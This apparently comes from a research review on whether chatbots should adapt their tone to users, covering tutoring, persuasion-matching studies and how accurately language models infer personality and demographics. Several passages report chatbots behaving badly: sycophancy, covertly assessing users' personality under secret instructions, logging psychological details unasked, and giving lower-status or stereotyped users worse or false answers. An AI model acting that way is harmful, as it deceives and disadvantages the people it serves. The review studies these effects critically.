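Wang and colleagues compared the two tutors separately within each group and did not report a test of the gap between groups. Their published figures imply a p value of about 0.3 for the gap by engineering background and about 0.14 by preference. The results fit the idea that politeness helps people who find a task hard, but they can't establish it. None of these four groups did worse with the polite tutor, so even if the gaps are real, a company could make its tutor polite for everyone.

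Extraversion did not change the overall benefit of politeness. Extraverts did learn the difficult concepts better from the polite tutor (p = 0.037), but this was one of many comparisons. Some other groupings, such as students who liked the tutor, were based on answers to questions asked after the lesson, when the tutor's manner could already have influenced them.

Later studies had mixed results. *The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System* (Wang and Johnson, 2008) reported further evidence that polite feedback can influence motivation and learning. Bruce McLaren and colleagues (2007) tested polite and direct versions of a chemistry tutor outside the laboratory and found only a small, non-significant trend in favour of politeness.

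McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer (2011) then separated college students by how much chemistry they already knew. On an immediate test, those who knew little scored roughly three quarters of a standard deviation higher if their tutor had been polite. Those who knew more scored about half a standard deviation lower with the polite tutor, though this was only a trend. On a delayed test, the beginners still had some advantage, while the others' disadvantage had almost disappeared. This is the closest that research on tutors has come to showing that a tone can help one group and harm another.

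Conversational wording, such as "your lungs" instead of "the lungs" in a lesson on breathing, is a similar change. Ginns, Martin and Marsh (2013) pooled experiments of this kind and found average gains of about 0.3 standard deviations in what people remembered and 0.5 in how well they applied it to new problems. These averages support a conversational style as a default for teaching, but they don't show whether it slows down readers who know the subject well.

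### A chatbot that copied each student's style

All of these tutors spoke in one of two styles that the researchers had picked. *User-Chatbot Similarity in Communication Style and Avatar Appearance for Enhanced Learning* (2025), a Tilburg University study, tested matching instead. In it, 88 students talked to a chatbot that either did or did not resemble them in writing style and, separately, in appearance. To imitate a student's style, the researchers built a linguistic profile from the student's writing and used it to guide ChatGPT's replies. They expected students to trust a chatbot more if it resembled them, and therefore to learn more from it.

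The study found no significant effects on learning, either directly or through trust. This result carries some weight because of how the study was designed. If people learn best from a style like their own, everyone with a matching chatbot should benefit, so the interaction can be tested by comparing the average results of students with and without a match. The study therefore didn't need the larger sample that testing an interaction usually requires. With about 44 students in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, but it could easily have missed one of 0.2.

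Students may also not have noticed that the chatbot was imitating them. Follow-up interviews and a small validation study suggested that some obstacles may keep people from seeing themselves in a chatbot. If students didn't recognise the style as their own, we can learn little from the main study about the effect of a convincing imitation.

### Learning styles and Project MATCH

The best-known attempt to match teaching to learners is the theory of learning styles, which sorts people into types such as "visual" and "verbal" and recommends teaching each type differently. Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues (2008), in *Learning Styles*, described the evidence needed to support the theory. Researchers must sort learners by style, randomly assign people of each style to different teaching methods and give everyone the same test. The results must show a disordinal interaction, meaning that different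 methods work best for different styles.

Pashler and colleagues found very few studies that used the right design, and several of those contradicted the theory. They accepted that people differ in how they like to learn, but they found no good evidence that teaching people in the way they like helps them learn more.

Project MATCH, an American trial that began in 1989, tested matching in medicine. It took eight years and cost $27 million. Its researchers randomly assigned about 1,700 people with alcohol problems to one of three therapies. One taught coping skills, one worked on motivation, and one prepared people for a twelve-step programme such as Alcoholics Anonymous. The researchers had predicted which kinds of patients would do best with each.

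The three therapies worked about equally well, and hardly any of the predicted matches appeared. The main exception was that outpatients with few other psychiatric problems drank on fewer days after the twelve-step therapy than after training in coping skills. The researchers concluded that matching patients to these therapies was unnecessary.

Critics objected that Project MATCH had no untreated group and that its therapists had far more training and supervision than ordinary counsellors. Without an untreated group, it is unclear how well any of the therapies worked, but this doesn't weaken the test of matching, which only requires comparing therapies. The objection about therapists is stronger, because a skilled therapist may adjust to each patient regardless of what the manual prescribes, which would make the three therapies more alike than they are with ordinary counsellors.

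Cronbach had first hoped to match people to jobs, but the research Shavelson describes did not support that either. In American military research, trained judges watched mechanics, infantrymen and others at work, and a test of general ability predicted performance about equally well whatever the job.

### Why interactions are so hard to pin down

Smith and Sechrest had warned psychotherapists about this in 1991, several years before Project MATCH published its results. They blamed small samples and what they called Type III errors, which means running the wrong experiment because the aptitude or the treatment is poorly understood. One study had found that a behavioural therapy for couples worked better for "egalitarian" couples, though only immediately after treatment. Another team would not know what to reproduce, because it could not tell which feature of those couples or which part of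 the therapy mattered.

They recommended checking that a treatment has its intended effect before asking whom it suits. For example, a therapy meant to work by raising self-esteem should at least raise self-esteem. They also wanted researchers to ask patients whether two supposedly different therapies felt any different. It is easy to ask chatbot users the same question about two tones, and the Tilburg interviews show why it matters.

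Smith and Sechrest also borrowed a more general argument from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. Suppose experienced therapists get no better results than beginners on average. If they do much better with some patients, they must do worse than beginners with others, which is hard to believe. So the interaction between experience and type of patient is probably small or absent. Smith and Sechrest suspected that researchers kept looking for interactions because they had already invested so much in the search.

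Dawes' argument is weaker for tone than for therapists' experience. A polite question could plausibly encourage a nervous beginner and waste an expert's time, but it is hard to see how ten years of practice would make a therapist harmful.

Researchers who still expect interactions can reply that most studies had little chance of finding them. Snow proposed testing a few of the most plausible ideas in large, long studies in real schools, with laboratory work to find out why they might be true. He also pointed out that anyone who gives two students different exercises is already acting as if an interaction exists. Tucker-Drob (2011) likewise saw great value in combining randomised experiments with measures of how individuals differ.

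Smith and Sechrest agreed that some interactions between treatment and patient are too obvious to need a study. Exposure to what they fear helps people with phobias, but nobody would treat depression by showing people depressing things. The disagreement is about subtler cases, where two treatments offer similar help in different ways. Warm and neutral answers that give the same advice also differ subtly, so large interactions would be surprising.

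### Which aptitudes are worth testing for tone

Prior knowledge of the task is the best candidate for what a chatbot should adapt its tone to. Matching teaching to prior knowledge has a known mechanism and a good record, and McLaren and colleagues found the expected pattern with tone itself. A person's knowledge also varies by task, so a nurse may want encouragement and full explanations when she asks about her tax return but only the number when she asks about a dose.

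Warm answers tend to be longer, so researchers would have to separate the effect of warmth from the effect of length. If experts do worse with a warm tone only when it adds words, the expertise reversal effect explains the result, and a short, warm answer would solve the problem. If they do worse even when the answers are equally long, something about the warmth itself must be responsible.

General ability is a reasonable second choice, though most of the evidence is about how lessons are structured. Anxiety is also plausible, especially for how a chatbot words corrections, but Peterson's results suggest measuring it together with ability, because a study that recorded anxiety alone might average two opposite effects and find no effect.

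Learners' stated preferences are a doubtful guide to how to teach them. In Wang's study, students who preferred indirect help seemed to gain the most from it, but in Peterson's, students preferred lessons that taught them less. Learning styles have also failed as a basis for teaching.

Extraversion and the other Big Five traits are a poor basis for adapting a chatbot's tone, at least when the aim is to help people learn. No well-supported theory explains why an extravert should understand a tax rule better from an exuberant chatbot, and Wang and colleagues found that extraversion made no difference to the overall benefit of politeness. After the Tilburg study, there is even less support for making a chatbot's personality resemble the user's.

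## What persuasion research found about matching message to person

Matching messages to personality has a better record in persuasion than in teaching. People who care how others see them respond better to an advertisement about looking good than to one about build quality, and hundreds of experiments have found similar effects. But an advertiser only needs people to agree, while someone who asks a chatbot for help also needs to notice when the answer is wrong. A match can make people more or less careful, depending on how it works.

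### Arguments and cues

Much of this research uses the *elaboration likelihood model*, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986. They use "elaboration" to mean thinking about a message. People who think hard about a message judge it by its arguments, while those who lack the time, ability or interest to do so rely on simple cues, such as whether the speaker seems likeable or expert. Most people fall somewhere between these extremes.

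*Elaboration and Validation Processes* (Briñol and Petty, 2015) describes an early test from 1981, in which Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman presented students with a proposal for a new exam policy at their university. The arguments were either strong or weak, and the speaker was an expert or someone with little credibility. Some students learned that the policy would start the next year and affect them, and others that it would start in ten years. Those who would face the exam found the strong arguments more convincing than the weak ones, whoever the speaker was. For the others, only the speaker's credibility made a difference.

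People also differ in how much they enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. Someone with a high need for cognition tends to weigh the arguments even when little is at stake, so the trait is an obvious one to measure in any study of how tone affects scrutiny.

Opinions people form by thinking also last longer. In experiments by Cárdaba and colleagues, a message in favour of a minority group reduced prejudice equally in people who thought about it a lot and those who thought about it little. But the new attitudes of those who thought more lasted longer and better resisted later attempts to change them. A questionnaire given straight after the message would not have shown this difference.

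Style alone can make some people scrutinize a message more and others less, a pattern called a disordinal interaction. Rhetorical questions encourage uninterested readers to think about a message, but they interrupt readers who are already concentrating. Cartoons and jokes have a similar effect, and a chatbot's friendly asides might too.

### What a match does to the reader

Many experiments on matching use a trait called *self-monitoring*. High self-monitors care about social approval, and low self-monitors care more about acting on their own values. In 1985 Snyder and DeBono showed both groups advertisements for various products. High self-monitors responded better to advertisements about the image a product would give them, and low self-monitors responded better to advertisements about its quality.

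Briñol and Petty distinguish several ways in which a match like this can work, mainly according to how much the reader is already thinking.

| How the match works | When it is likely | Effect on a strong argument | Effect on a weak argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a cue | The reader is hardly thinking | Helps | Helps |
| As a spur to scrutiny | The reader might or might not think | Helps | Hurts |
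| As a bias | The reader is already thinking hard | Helps | Helps, unless the flaws are obvious |
| As a boost to confidence | The reader has thought hard and notices the match afterwards | Helps | Hurts |

When a match acts as a cue, a reader who is barely paying attention notices that the message mentions something they value and assumes the message is right. When a match prompts scrutiny, the reader decides that the message concerns them and reads it more closely. A match can also bias people who are already reading closely, so that they think of more reasons to agree. In *Cognitive processing and the functional matching effect in persuasion*, Lavine and Snyder studied this with messages in favour of voting and proposed that a matched message persuades because its arguments seem better to the reader.

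A match can also affect how much confidence people have in their own thoughts. In a 2014 experiment by Santos and colleagues, people read strong or weak arguments in favour of a fictional company and then played either a violent or a non-violent video game. When the game matched how aggressive a player was, the player relied more on the thoughts they had already had about the company. The match therefore made strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so, although it had nothing to do with the company. The players seem to have filled in the aggression questionnaire after the game, so the game may have affected their answers.

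The model allows a match to help, hurt or do nothing, so it can explain almost any result after the fact. It predicts a result only if researchers decide beforehand how much participants will be thinking, or measure it.

### Crossing the match with the strength of the argument

Matching a message to a person can act as a cue to agree, or it can lead the person to scrutinize the arguments more closely. To tell these effects apart, researchers have to vary the quality of the arguments as well as the match, because both effects would make a message with strong arguments more persuasive.

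Petty and Wegener ran such an experiment in 1998. High and low self-monitors read messages about a product's image or its quality. The strong versions promised lasting beauty or effectiveness, and the weak versions promised them only for a moment. Argument strength affected people's attitudes more when the message matched their self-monitoring. This is what the model predicts if a match makes people read more carefully.

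Wheeler, Petty and Bizer (2005), in *Self-Schema Matching and Attitude Change*, also found that argument quality made more difference when an advertisement matched the reader. A match could therefore raise persuasion if the arguments were strong or lower it if they were weak. Their first experiment matched advertisements to people's extraversion, a Big Five trait, and their second to people's need for cognition.

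*A match made in the laboratory* reports two experiments that reversed the procedure. The researchers used subtle reminders to bring a trait such as extraversion to mind, then showed people an advertisement that did or did not match it. People again paid more attention to argument quality when the advertisement matched. These experiments are weaker evidence than the others because many effects of such reminders have failed to replicate.

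Petty helped create the model and worked on much of this research, but other teams have also found that matching increases scrutiny. These results come from situations where people could be led to think more. If readers are busy or bored, the model predicts that the same match will act as a cue.

The difference matters a great deal for a chatbot. In this invented example, a chatbot gives 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones.

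| Tone | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 78 |
| Matched, acting as a cue | 81 of 90 | 7 of 10 | 88 |
| Matched, encouraging scrutiny | 81 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 84 |

Users accept the same number of correct answers with either matched tone, so the four extra acceptances with the tone that acts as a cue are all acceptances of wrong answers. A company that counted only acceptances would still prefer that tone.

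Nobody can tell from advertising experiments which row describes real chatbot users. Someone who wants a quick fact while cooking is probably not thinking much, so a congenial tone may well act as a cue. If the same person asks about a lump, they may read every line of the answer. A congenial tone then has less room to increase scrutiny and might bias it instead. A study of tone therefore needs to include some wrong answers, and tasks that vary in how much they matter to people.

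### How much matching adds

*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 702 experiments, with about 206,000 participants, that matched messages to people's motives, such as their goals, values or concerns. On average, matched messages were more persuasive than comparison messages by about 0.4 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of 0.20. If one random person read a matched message and another read a comparison message, the first would be more persuaded about 61% of the time. Other kinds of matching, for example to age or beliefs about health, have usually produced correlations below 0.10.

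The results varied widely around that average. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues estimate that about half of all effects would be 0.20 or larger and about one in ten would be -0.20 or lower. In those cases the matched message would clearly do worse than the alternative. These are differences between experimental results, though, so they don't show that one person in ten reacts badly.

Researchers' choices about what to publish may also have raised the average. In tests of whether two groups preferred different messages, a large share of the results were only just statistically significant. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues saw this as a possible sign of upward bias in those tests, but found little evidence that it changed their main conclusions.

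The benefit also depended on what matched messages were compared with. They had an advantage of 0.30 over messages that conflicted with people's motives, but only 0.17 over generic ones. An experiment that compares matched messages with conflicting ones may therefore mostly measure the harm done by the conflicting ones.

### When a neutral message does as well

Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, tested this by adding a neutral message. They asked 1,101 American adults about their politics and showed each person one of three advertisements for a fictional charity that worked on crime and policing. The liberal version promoted services such as education for people with criminal records, the conservative version promoted neighbourhood watch groups, and the neutral version promoted programmes designed with community leaders.

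This table shows the predicted difference in attitudes towards the charity between each of the two political versions and the neutral one. The differences are in standard deviations, calculated from the published regression.

| Reader | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately liberal (2 on a 7-point scale) | +0.07 | -1.05 |
| In the middle (4) | -0.27 | -0.49 |
| Moderately conservative (6) | -0.60 | +0.07 |

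Liberals preferred the liberal version to the conservative one by 1.12 standard deviations, and conservatives preferred the conservative one by 0.67. These gaps make the case for matching look stronger than it is, because they leave out the neutral version. A charity that sent everyone the neutral version would lose almost nothing among these liberals and conservatives, and would do better with people in the middle. Only people with strong political views clearly responded better to a matched message than to the neutral one.

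A disordinal interaction, where each of two treatments works better for a different group, isn't enough to justify personalisation, because a third treatment might suit everyone. A study that compares an exuberant chatbot with a reserved one should therefore also include a neutral one.

Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues deliberately chose a subject on which Americans are hostile to each other's values, and their advertisements named their political side. A chatbot with the wrong level of warmth would probably put people off much less than an advertisement from the opposing side. The researchers also note that matching may add more in other settings, as the larger set of 702 experiments suggests.

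### When matching backfires

In *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*, Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021) say that most researchers have concluded that matching is good for persuasion, but they also describe cases where it made a message less effective. Even a good match can make a message less persuasive if it draws attention to poor arguments.

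*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports two studies of donation appeals, some of which addressed the reader as a member of a particular demographic group. Appeals written for a group the reader didn't belong to consistently did worse than generic ones. Appeals written for the reader's own group raised more money than generic ones, but only in the second study. The writers in that study wrote for their own demographic group, while those in the first had the harder task of writing for several groups.

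Matching by group can also fail because it assumes people identify with the group. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder cite evidence that messages tailored to race or ethnicity work less well as people become part of other cultures. They suggest tailoring could even provoke resistance, for example if a message to a separatist stressed their official citizenship. A chatbot that inferred a user's tastes from their age or gender would risk the same mistake.

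People may also object if they notice that someone is targeting them. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* warns that too much personalisation could backfire if it feels invasive or creepy. This is plausible, but it isn't an experimental result. It also applies more when the chatbot infers what tone a user wants than when the user picks one from a menu, because someone who gets a cheerful tone without asking for it may wonder what the company knows about them.

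### Messages written by language models

Before language models, someone had to write each version of a message by hand. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write them from only one short prompt that named or described what to match, such as a personality trait or political ideology. The messages included product advertisements and appeals for action on climate change. Across four studies with 1,788 participants in total, people found the matched messages more persuasive, particularly those for extraversion and openness, and in some cases were willing to pay more for the product.

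In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found a similar advantage for political advertisements matched to personality, although *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes the individual effects as small. They also showed that software can automatically produce and check such advertisements in large numbers.

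However, a language model may change a message's content as well as its style. Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026), in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, asked GPT-4 to advertise a smartwatch to people who were "open to new experiences and artistic" and to people who were "down-to-earth and traditional". The first advertisement described the watch as a "timepiece of art" and included little about its functions. The second promised quick access to health data, calls and payments. A reader might have preferred the second because it explained what the watch did, rather than because it matched their personality.

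In the first study, 189 people in China compared pairs of messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination. Each pair had one version for people high in a trait, either openness or conscientiousness, and one for people low in it. Only one of the four combinations of trait and topic showed a significant matching effect. Conscientious people preferred the vaccine message written for conscientious people about 0.7 standard deviations more strongly than other people did.

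In the second study, with 219 new participants, Xu and colleagues told GPT-4 to cover the same main points in both versions. For example, both smartwatch advertisements now had to mention health monitoring, calls and payments. This time nearly all the comparisons showed a significant matching effect, of 0.32 to 0.45 standard deviations. In a third study, with 210 people and five new topics, 16 of 18 comparisons showed a significant effect.

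Xu and colleagues conclude that matching works more reliably when the content is fixed. This is plausible, but their first two studies don't establish it. They tested free and fixed content on different people and did not test whether the matching effects differed. With about 90 people on each side of a comparison, the first study had only about a two in three chance of detecting an effect of 0.35, even before the correction for multiple tests, so it may have missed some real effects. The one combination that worked with free content had a smaller effect once the content was fixed, perhaps because part of the original match had been in the content.

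The later two studies are some of the most relevant to tone because they mainly varied the wording. They show that personality is related to which wording people prefer when the main points are the same. They don't show whether the preferred wording changes what people do or how carefully they read. Participants saw both versions side by side, which makes differences in style easy to notice, and then said which was more persuasive. They filled in the personality questionnaire last, so the advertisements may have influenced their answers.

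The third study also found that the topic often mattered as much as the person. People tended to prefer the style they expected for the topic, regardless of their own personality.

| Topic | Style preferred overall | Strength of preference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Music festival | Extraverted | 0.65 to 0.74 |
| Disaster relief | Agreeable | 0.49 to 0.52 |
| Photography workshop | Open to experience | 0.31 to 0.35 |
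| Surprise toys in sealed boxes | Low in conscientiousness | 0.18 to 0.20 |
| Bottled water | None | Below 0.20 |

For the music festival, even introverts seem to have preferred the extraverted advertisement. The largest matching effect in the study was 0.68, which would put introverts' preference only about 0.34 below the overall average, still well on the extraverted side. This is an ordinal interaction, meaning that personality changes the strength of the preference but not its direction, so the organisers could send everyone the same lively advertisement. Personality could more easily change which version was better for bottled water, where people had no shared idea of how an advertisement should sound.

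Chatbot users may similarly expect one tone for a bereavement and another for a tax form, so adapting the tone to the task might achieve more than adapting it to the person.

### Why large studies find so little

*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) summarises research in which messages tailored to personality or values beat generic ones, but also cites large studies in which targeting with personal data added little beyond a strong generic prompt. Hackenburg and Margetts, one of the teams with a null result, studied political messages. Both sets of findings can be right, because the researchers often asked different questions.

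The strength of the competing message explains part of the difference. Xu and colleagues compared each message with one written for the opposite kind of person, while the large studies compared targeted messages with good messages written for everyone. A modern language model can write a clear, well-argued generic message, which leaves less for personal data to improve. *Sensed but Not Told* also describes a result in which GPT-4 did better than human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponents. That comparison can't show how much of the advantage came from the information, because that would require testing the same model with and without it.

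The studies also match messages to different characteristics. Someone advertising a smartwatch can get a better idea of what to mention from knowing that a customer values practicality than from knowing that she is a 45-year-old woman. This may explain why matching on age and similar facts has weaker average results, although demographic matching did work in the second donation study.

Rating a message as persuasive is different from changing one's mind. People may recognise that an advertisement suits them and still not want the product. *Sensed but Not Told* cites experiments in which chatbots that varied in emotional language and expressed personality asked people to give to charity. The chatbot's style changed how much people trusted it and how much empathy they felt, but had no consistent effect on whether they donated.

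## How well a chatbot can guess a user's traits, and what wrong guesses cost

In most persuasion experiments, researchers learned people's traits from a questionnaire, but a chatbot usually has only what the user has typed. Language models have guessed personality from ordinary requests for help only slightly more accurately than a coin toss. Choosing a tone based on such poor guesses can work worse on average than using one tone for everybody.

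### From a message to a tone

Suppose someone writes, "Sorry to bother you again, but is it ok if I send this tomorrow instead??" A system that adapts its tone to the user's personality would go through four steps.

1. It picks up cues, such as the apology and the doubled question mark.
2. It turns the cues into an estimate of a trait, say 4 out of 5 for neuroticism.
3. It applies a rule that links the estimate to a tone, such as "reassure anyone above 3".
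4. It writes the reply in that tone.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The writer may have apologized just to be polite, or may be nervous about this one deadline but calm about everything else. The rule may be bad, because anxious people might do better with a short, factual answer. The chatbot may also gush when it was only supposed to reassure.

The cues that are easiest to measure are not much use for guessing a user's personality. *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026) found that people's Big Five traits did not reliably predict how many turns they took, how many questions they asked or how long they spent talking to an assistant. A system can't conclude that a talkative user is an extravert, so it has to rely on what people write about and how they word it.

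The estimate may be *explicit*, meaning the system writes it down, as ChatGPT does with some of its memories. Researchers from Germany, India and the Netherlands studied 2,050 memory entries from the accounts of ChatGPT users who had requested their data under European law. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and 52% contained psychological details. One user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user loved Nirvana. OpenAI has changed the memory system since then. Users can at least read and correct an entry like this.

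The estimate can also be *implicit*, existing only as a pattern of numbers inside the model while it processes the conversation. In that case nobody has written a rule for the third step either, and the model has learned in training to answer some kinds of people differently. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) gives an example close to tone. The researchers found directions in a model's internal numbers that tracked assumptions such as whether the user wanted emotional support. Shifting the numbers along these directions made the model less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter or agree at the expense of accuracy. The researchers caution that the directions may partly reflect wording that tends to accompany the assumption.

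### How accurate the guesses are

Researchers usually compare a model's guesses with people's own questionnaire answers and report the correlation, which is 0 for useless guesses and 1 for perfect ones. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the latest 200 Facebook updates from each of 1,000 people. The average correlation across the Big Five personality traits was 0.29. Facebook friends, who had rated 68 of these people on a short questionnaire, did about as well, with an average correlation of 0.30.

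Chats can reveal more about a user's personality than posts do, or much less, depending on the chatbot's instructions. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024), 566 Americans exchanged 15 messages each with a GPT-4 chatbot. Some talked to a chatbot with secret instructions to assess their personality, some to one instructed to get to know them, and some to an ordinary helpful assistant. The average correlations between inferred and measured personality traits were 0.44, 0.22 and 0.12, respectively.

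A correlation is hard to picture, but it can be converted into the share of people who land in the wrong half of a trait, such as introverts whom the model places among the more extraverted half. If the guesses and the questionnaire scores follow a joint normal distribution (the two-variable version of the bell curve), that share is

1/2 - arcsin(r)/π,

where r is the correlation and the arcsine is in radians. For r = 0.443, the arcsine is 0.459, and dividing by π gives 0.146, so about 35% of people land in the wrong half. A coin toss would put 50% there.

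| What the model had to go on | Average correlation | Users in the wrong half |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with an ordinary assistant | 0.12 | 46% |
| Chat with a chatbot getting to know the user | 0.22 | 43% |
| 200 Facebook updates | 0.29 | 41% |
| Chat with a chatbot assessing personality | 0.44 | 35% |

These mistakes also affect people further from the middle. By the same reasoning, someone more extraverted than 84% of the population would still be placed in the introverted half about 45% of the time after a chat with the ordinary assistant, and about 31% of the time after the covert assessment.

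Later studies fit this pattern. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), scores from a guided chatbot conversation correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.38 to 0.58, which would put 30% to 38% of people in the wrong half. Participants rated the two profiles as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5, although their scores differed significantly for agreeableness and extraversion. Users may therefore miss a wrong guess even when they see it.

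Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, used recorded interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. Three newer models, including GPT-4.1 Mini, did worse than GPT-4 had with Facebook updates. The highest correlation between a model's guesses and people's test scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait exceeded 0.15. This may be partly because the ten-question personality test measures each trait with only two questions. In a separate check, a model gave nearly the same scores when run three times on the same interviews. A company that tested its system only for consistency could therefore miss that most of the guesses were wrong.

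The most realistic data come from *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, for which Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 real ChatGPT conversations from 668 people. They trained a small language model to sort users into three levels of each trait, and it beat chance only in some cases. In conversations about relationships and personal reflection, its accuracy for extraversion was 44% above the baseline, one of its better results. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) gives the top accuracy as 60%. That figure means little without knowing how many people were at each level, because a system that labels everyone "medium" will be right about everyone at the medium level. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) tested five models on the simpler task of sorting people into high and low, and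 found that no set-up was consistently reliable.

The best models of late 2026 are much more capable than any of these and may guess traits more accurately. But any guess is limited by what the user writes, and a request to fix a spreadsheet formula gives very little evidence of how sociable the writer is. A chatbot can gather more evidence by steering the conversation towards personal matters, as the covert assessor did. People in that experiment found it just as pleasant as the chatbot that was getting to know them. Still, it would be simpler to ask users what tone they want.

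### Who gets misjudged

Peters and Matz found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both made larger errors for men than for women when scoring conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-3.5 also made larger errors for older users on some traits, but GPT-4 did not. The models ranked people about equally well within each sex and age group. The larger errors for men came mostly from scoring them too high or too low as a group. For example, women rated themselves as slightly more agreeable than men did, but the models' scores showed a much larger gap. A system that used one cut-off for everyone would therefore treat too many men as disagreeable and too many women as agreeable.

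In the chat experiment, Peters and colleagues found few differences by gender, age, race, education or income, but they call this finding preliminary because the groups were small. They did not compare people by dialect or first language.

Research suggests that language matters a lot for demographic guesses. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message in which someone stated their age, gender or similar facts, then asked Llama 3.3, Meta's openly available model, to guess those facts from the remaining messages.

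The model correctly identified 89% of the men but 50% of the women. It placed about half of the Pakistani users and a quarter of the Nigerians in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain, and it correctly identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. Its written explanations relied on four stereotypes: that people who discuss technical topics are men, that people with technical skill are Westerners, that people who write fluent English are Americans, and that people with modern interests are young. The stereotype about fluent English mostly did not affect Brazilians, because many of them wrote in Portuguese.

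So wrong guesses fall mainly on people who don't fit a stereotype, such as a woman in Lagos who writes software. More text may not help her, because each further question about code reinforces the wrong guess.

### The estimate inside the model

Researchers can partly read a model's implicit estimate of a user with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a user's trait from the model's internal numbers. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built probes for age, gender, education and socio-economic status in Llama 2, an older Meta model. They lacked a suitable set of real conversations, so they had language models play users of each kind. On new simulated conversations, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

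*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) concludes that the probes' accuracy neither establishes nor rules out that the model keeps an internal estimate of who it is talking to. A simple classifier can reach 92% to 98% accuracy by counting short strings of text in the same conversations, without looking inside the model, because the role-played users revealed their traits in what they wrote.

The second half of the experiment is more convincing. Chen and colleagues shifted the model's internal numbers in the direction that the probes linked to a particular kind of user, and the answers changed. Before the change, the chatbot offered both direct and connecting flights when asked about getting to Hawaii. After they set the user's status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights. They asked 30 questions for each attribute, and GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the kind of user in 93% to 100%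 of cases. This shows that the model can answer differently for different people, but the experiment didn't measure how often it does so without these changes.

Chen and colleagues then displayed the estimates on a dashboard while 19 people chatted. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over the whole conversation, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), though with so few people this gap may be due to chance. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses. Another participant set her gender to male on the dashboard, got better answers and said this made her sad. When a man planning ten days in the Maldives set his status to low, the chatbot cut the trip to eight days.

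Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, improved on the role-played data by using real conversations, plus prompts written to provoke unsafe answers. They asked three newer models multiple-choice questions about each user and trained a small add-on to capture the answers in 128 numbers. Editing those numbers in one model changed its answer about the user 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random edit of the same size. The edits were not very precise, since they also changed answers about the user's other attributes 37% of the time.

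They also tested the older kind of probe, trained on users who state their attributes outright. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored about 0.98 on similar statements but only about 0.4 on natural conversations. High accuracy in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of accuracy in everyday chats. Even the better method recovers only the model's assumptions about a user, which may be false.

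*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested how easily stereotypes lead chatbots to make assumptions about a user's traits. Simulated users asked three models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits. When the topics were stereotypically Asian, a probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations with Google's Gemma 2, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. In Llama 3.1, the figure rose only from zero to 24.6%.

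Telling a chatbot who you are helps, but doesn't always prevent a wrong guess. Some simulated users stated their gender and then talked about hobbies associated with another gender, and Llama's internal estimate of their gender was wrong in up to 38.6% of these conversations. Asking a chatbot what it assumes doesn't help much, because the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of their answers. Yet when a user asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", Llama filled the story with Korean street food and K-pop.

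Neplenbroek and colleagues could correct the chatbot's internal estimate of a user's identity when the user had stated it. When the user had not, they tried to push the estimate towards "no information", but the answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. They also cite earlier research in which chatbots inferred race from dialect and recommended less suitable neighbourhoods and colleges to Black users than to white users.

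These experiments mostly measured content, such as flights and films, rather than warmth or formality. Some people using the dashboard noticed small shifts in tone, but nobody measured them.

### When guessing beats one tone for everyone

In the invented example, a warm tone adds 0.3 points to the work of 70% of users and takes 0.5 points from the work of the other 30%, so using it for everyone raises the average by 0.06 points. Suppose the company instead guesses which group each user belongs to, and its guess is right with probability a in both groups. It gives the warm tone to users it places in the first group and the neutral tone to the rest.

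Users who benefit from warmth get it when the guess is right, which adds 0.7 × a × 0.3 = 0.21a to the average. Users whom warmth harms get it when the guess is wrong, which subtracts 0.3 × (1 - a) × 0.5 = 0.15 - 0.15a. The average gain is therefore

0.21a - (0.15 - 0.15a) = 0.36a - 0.15.

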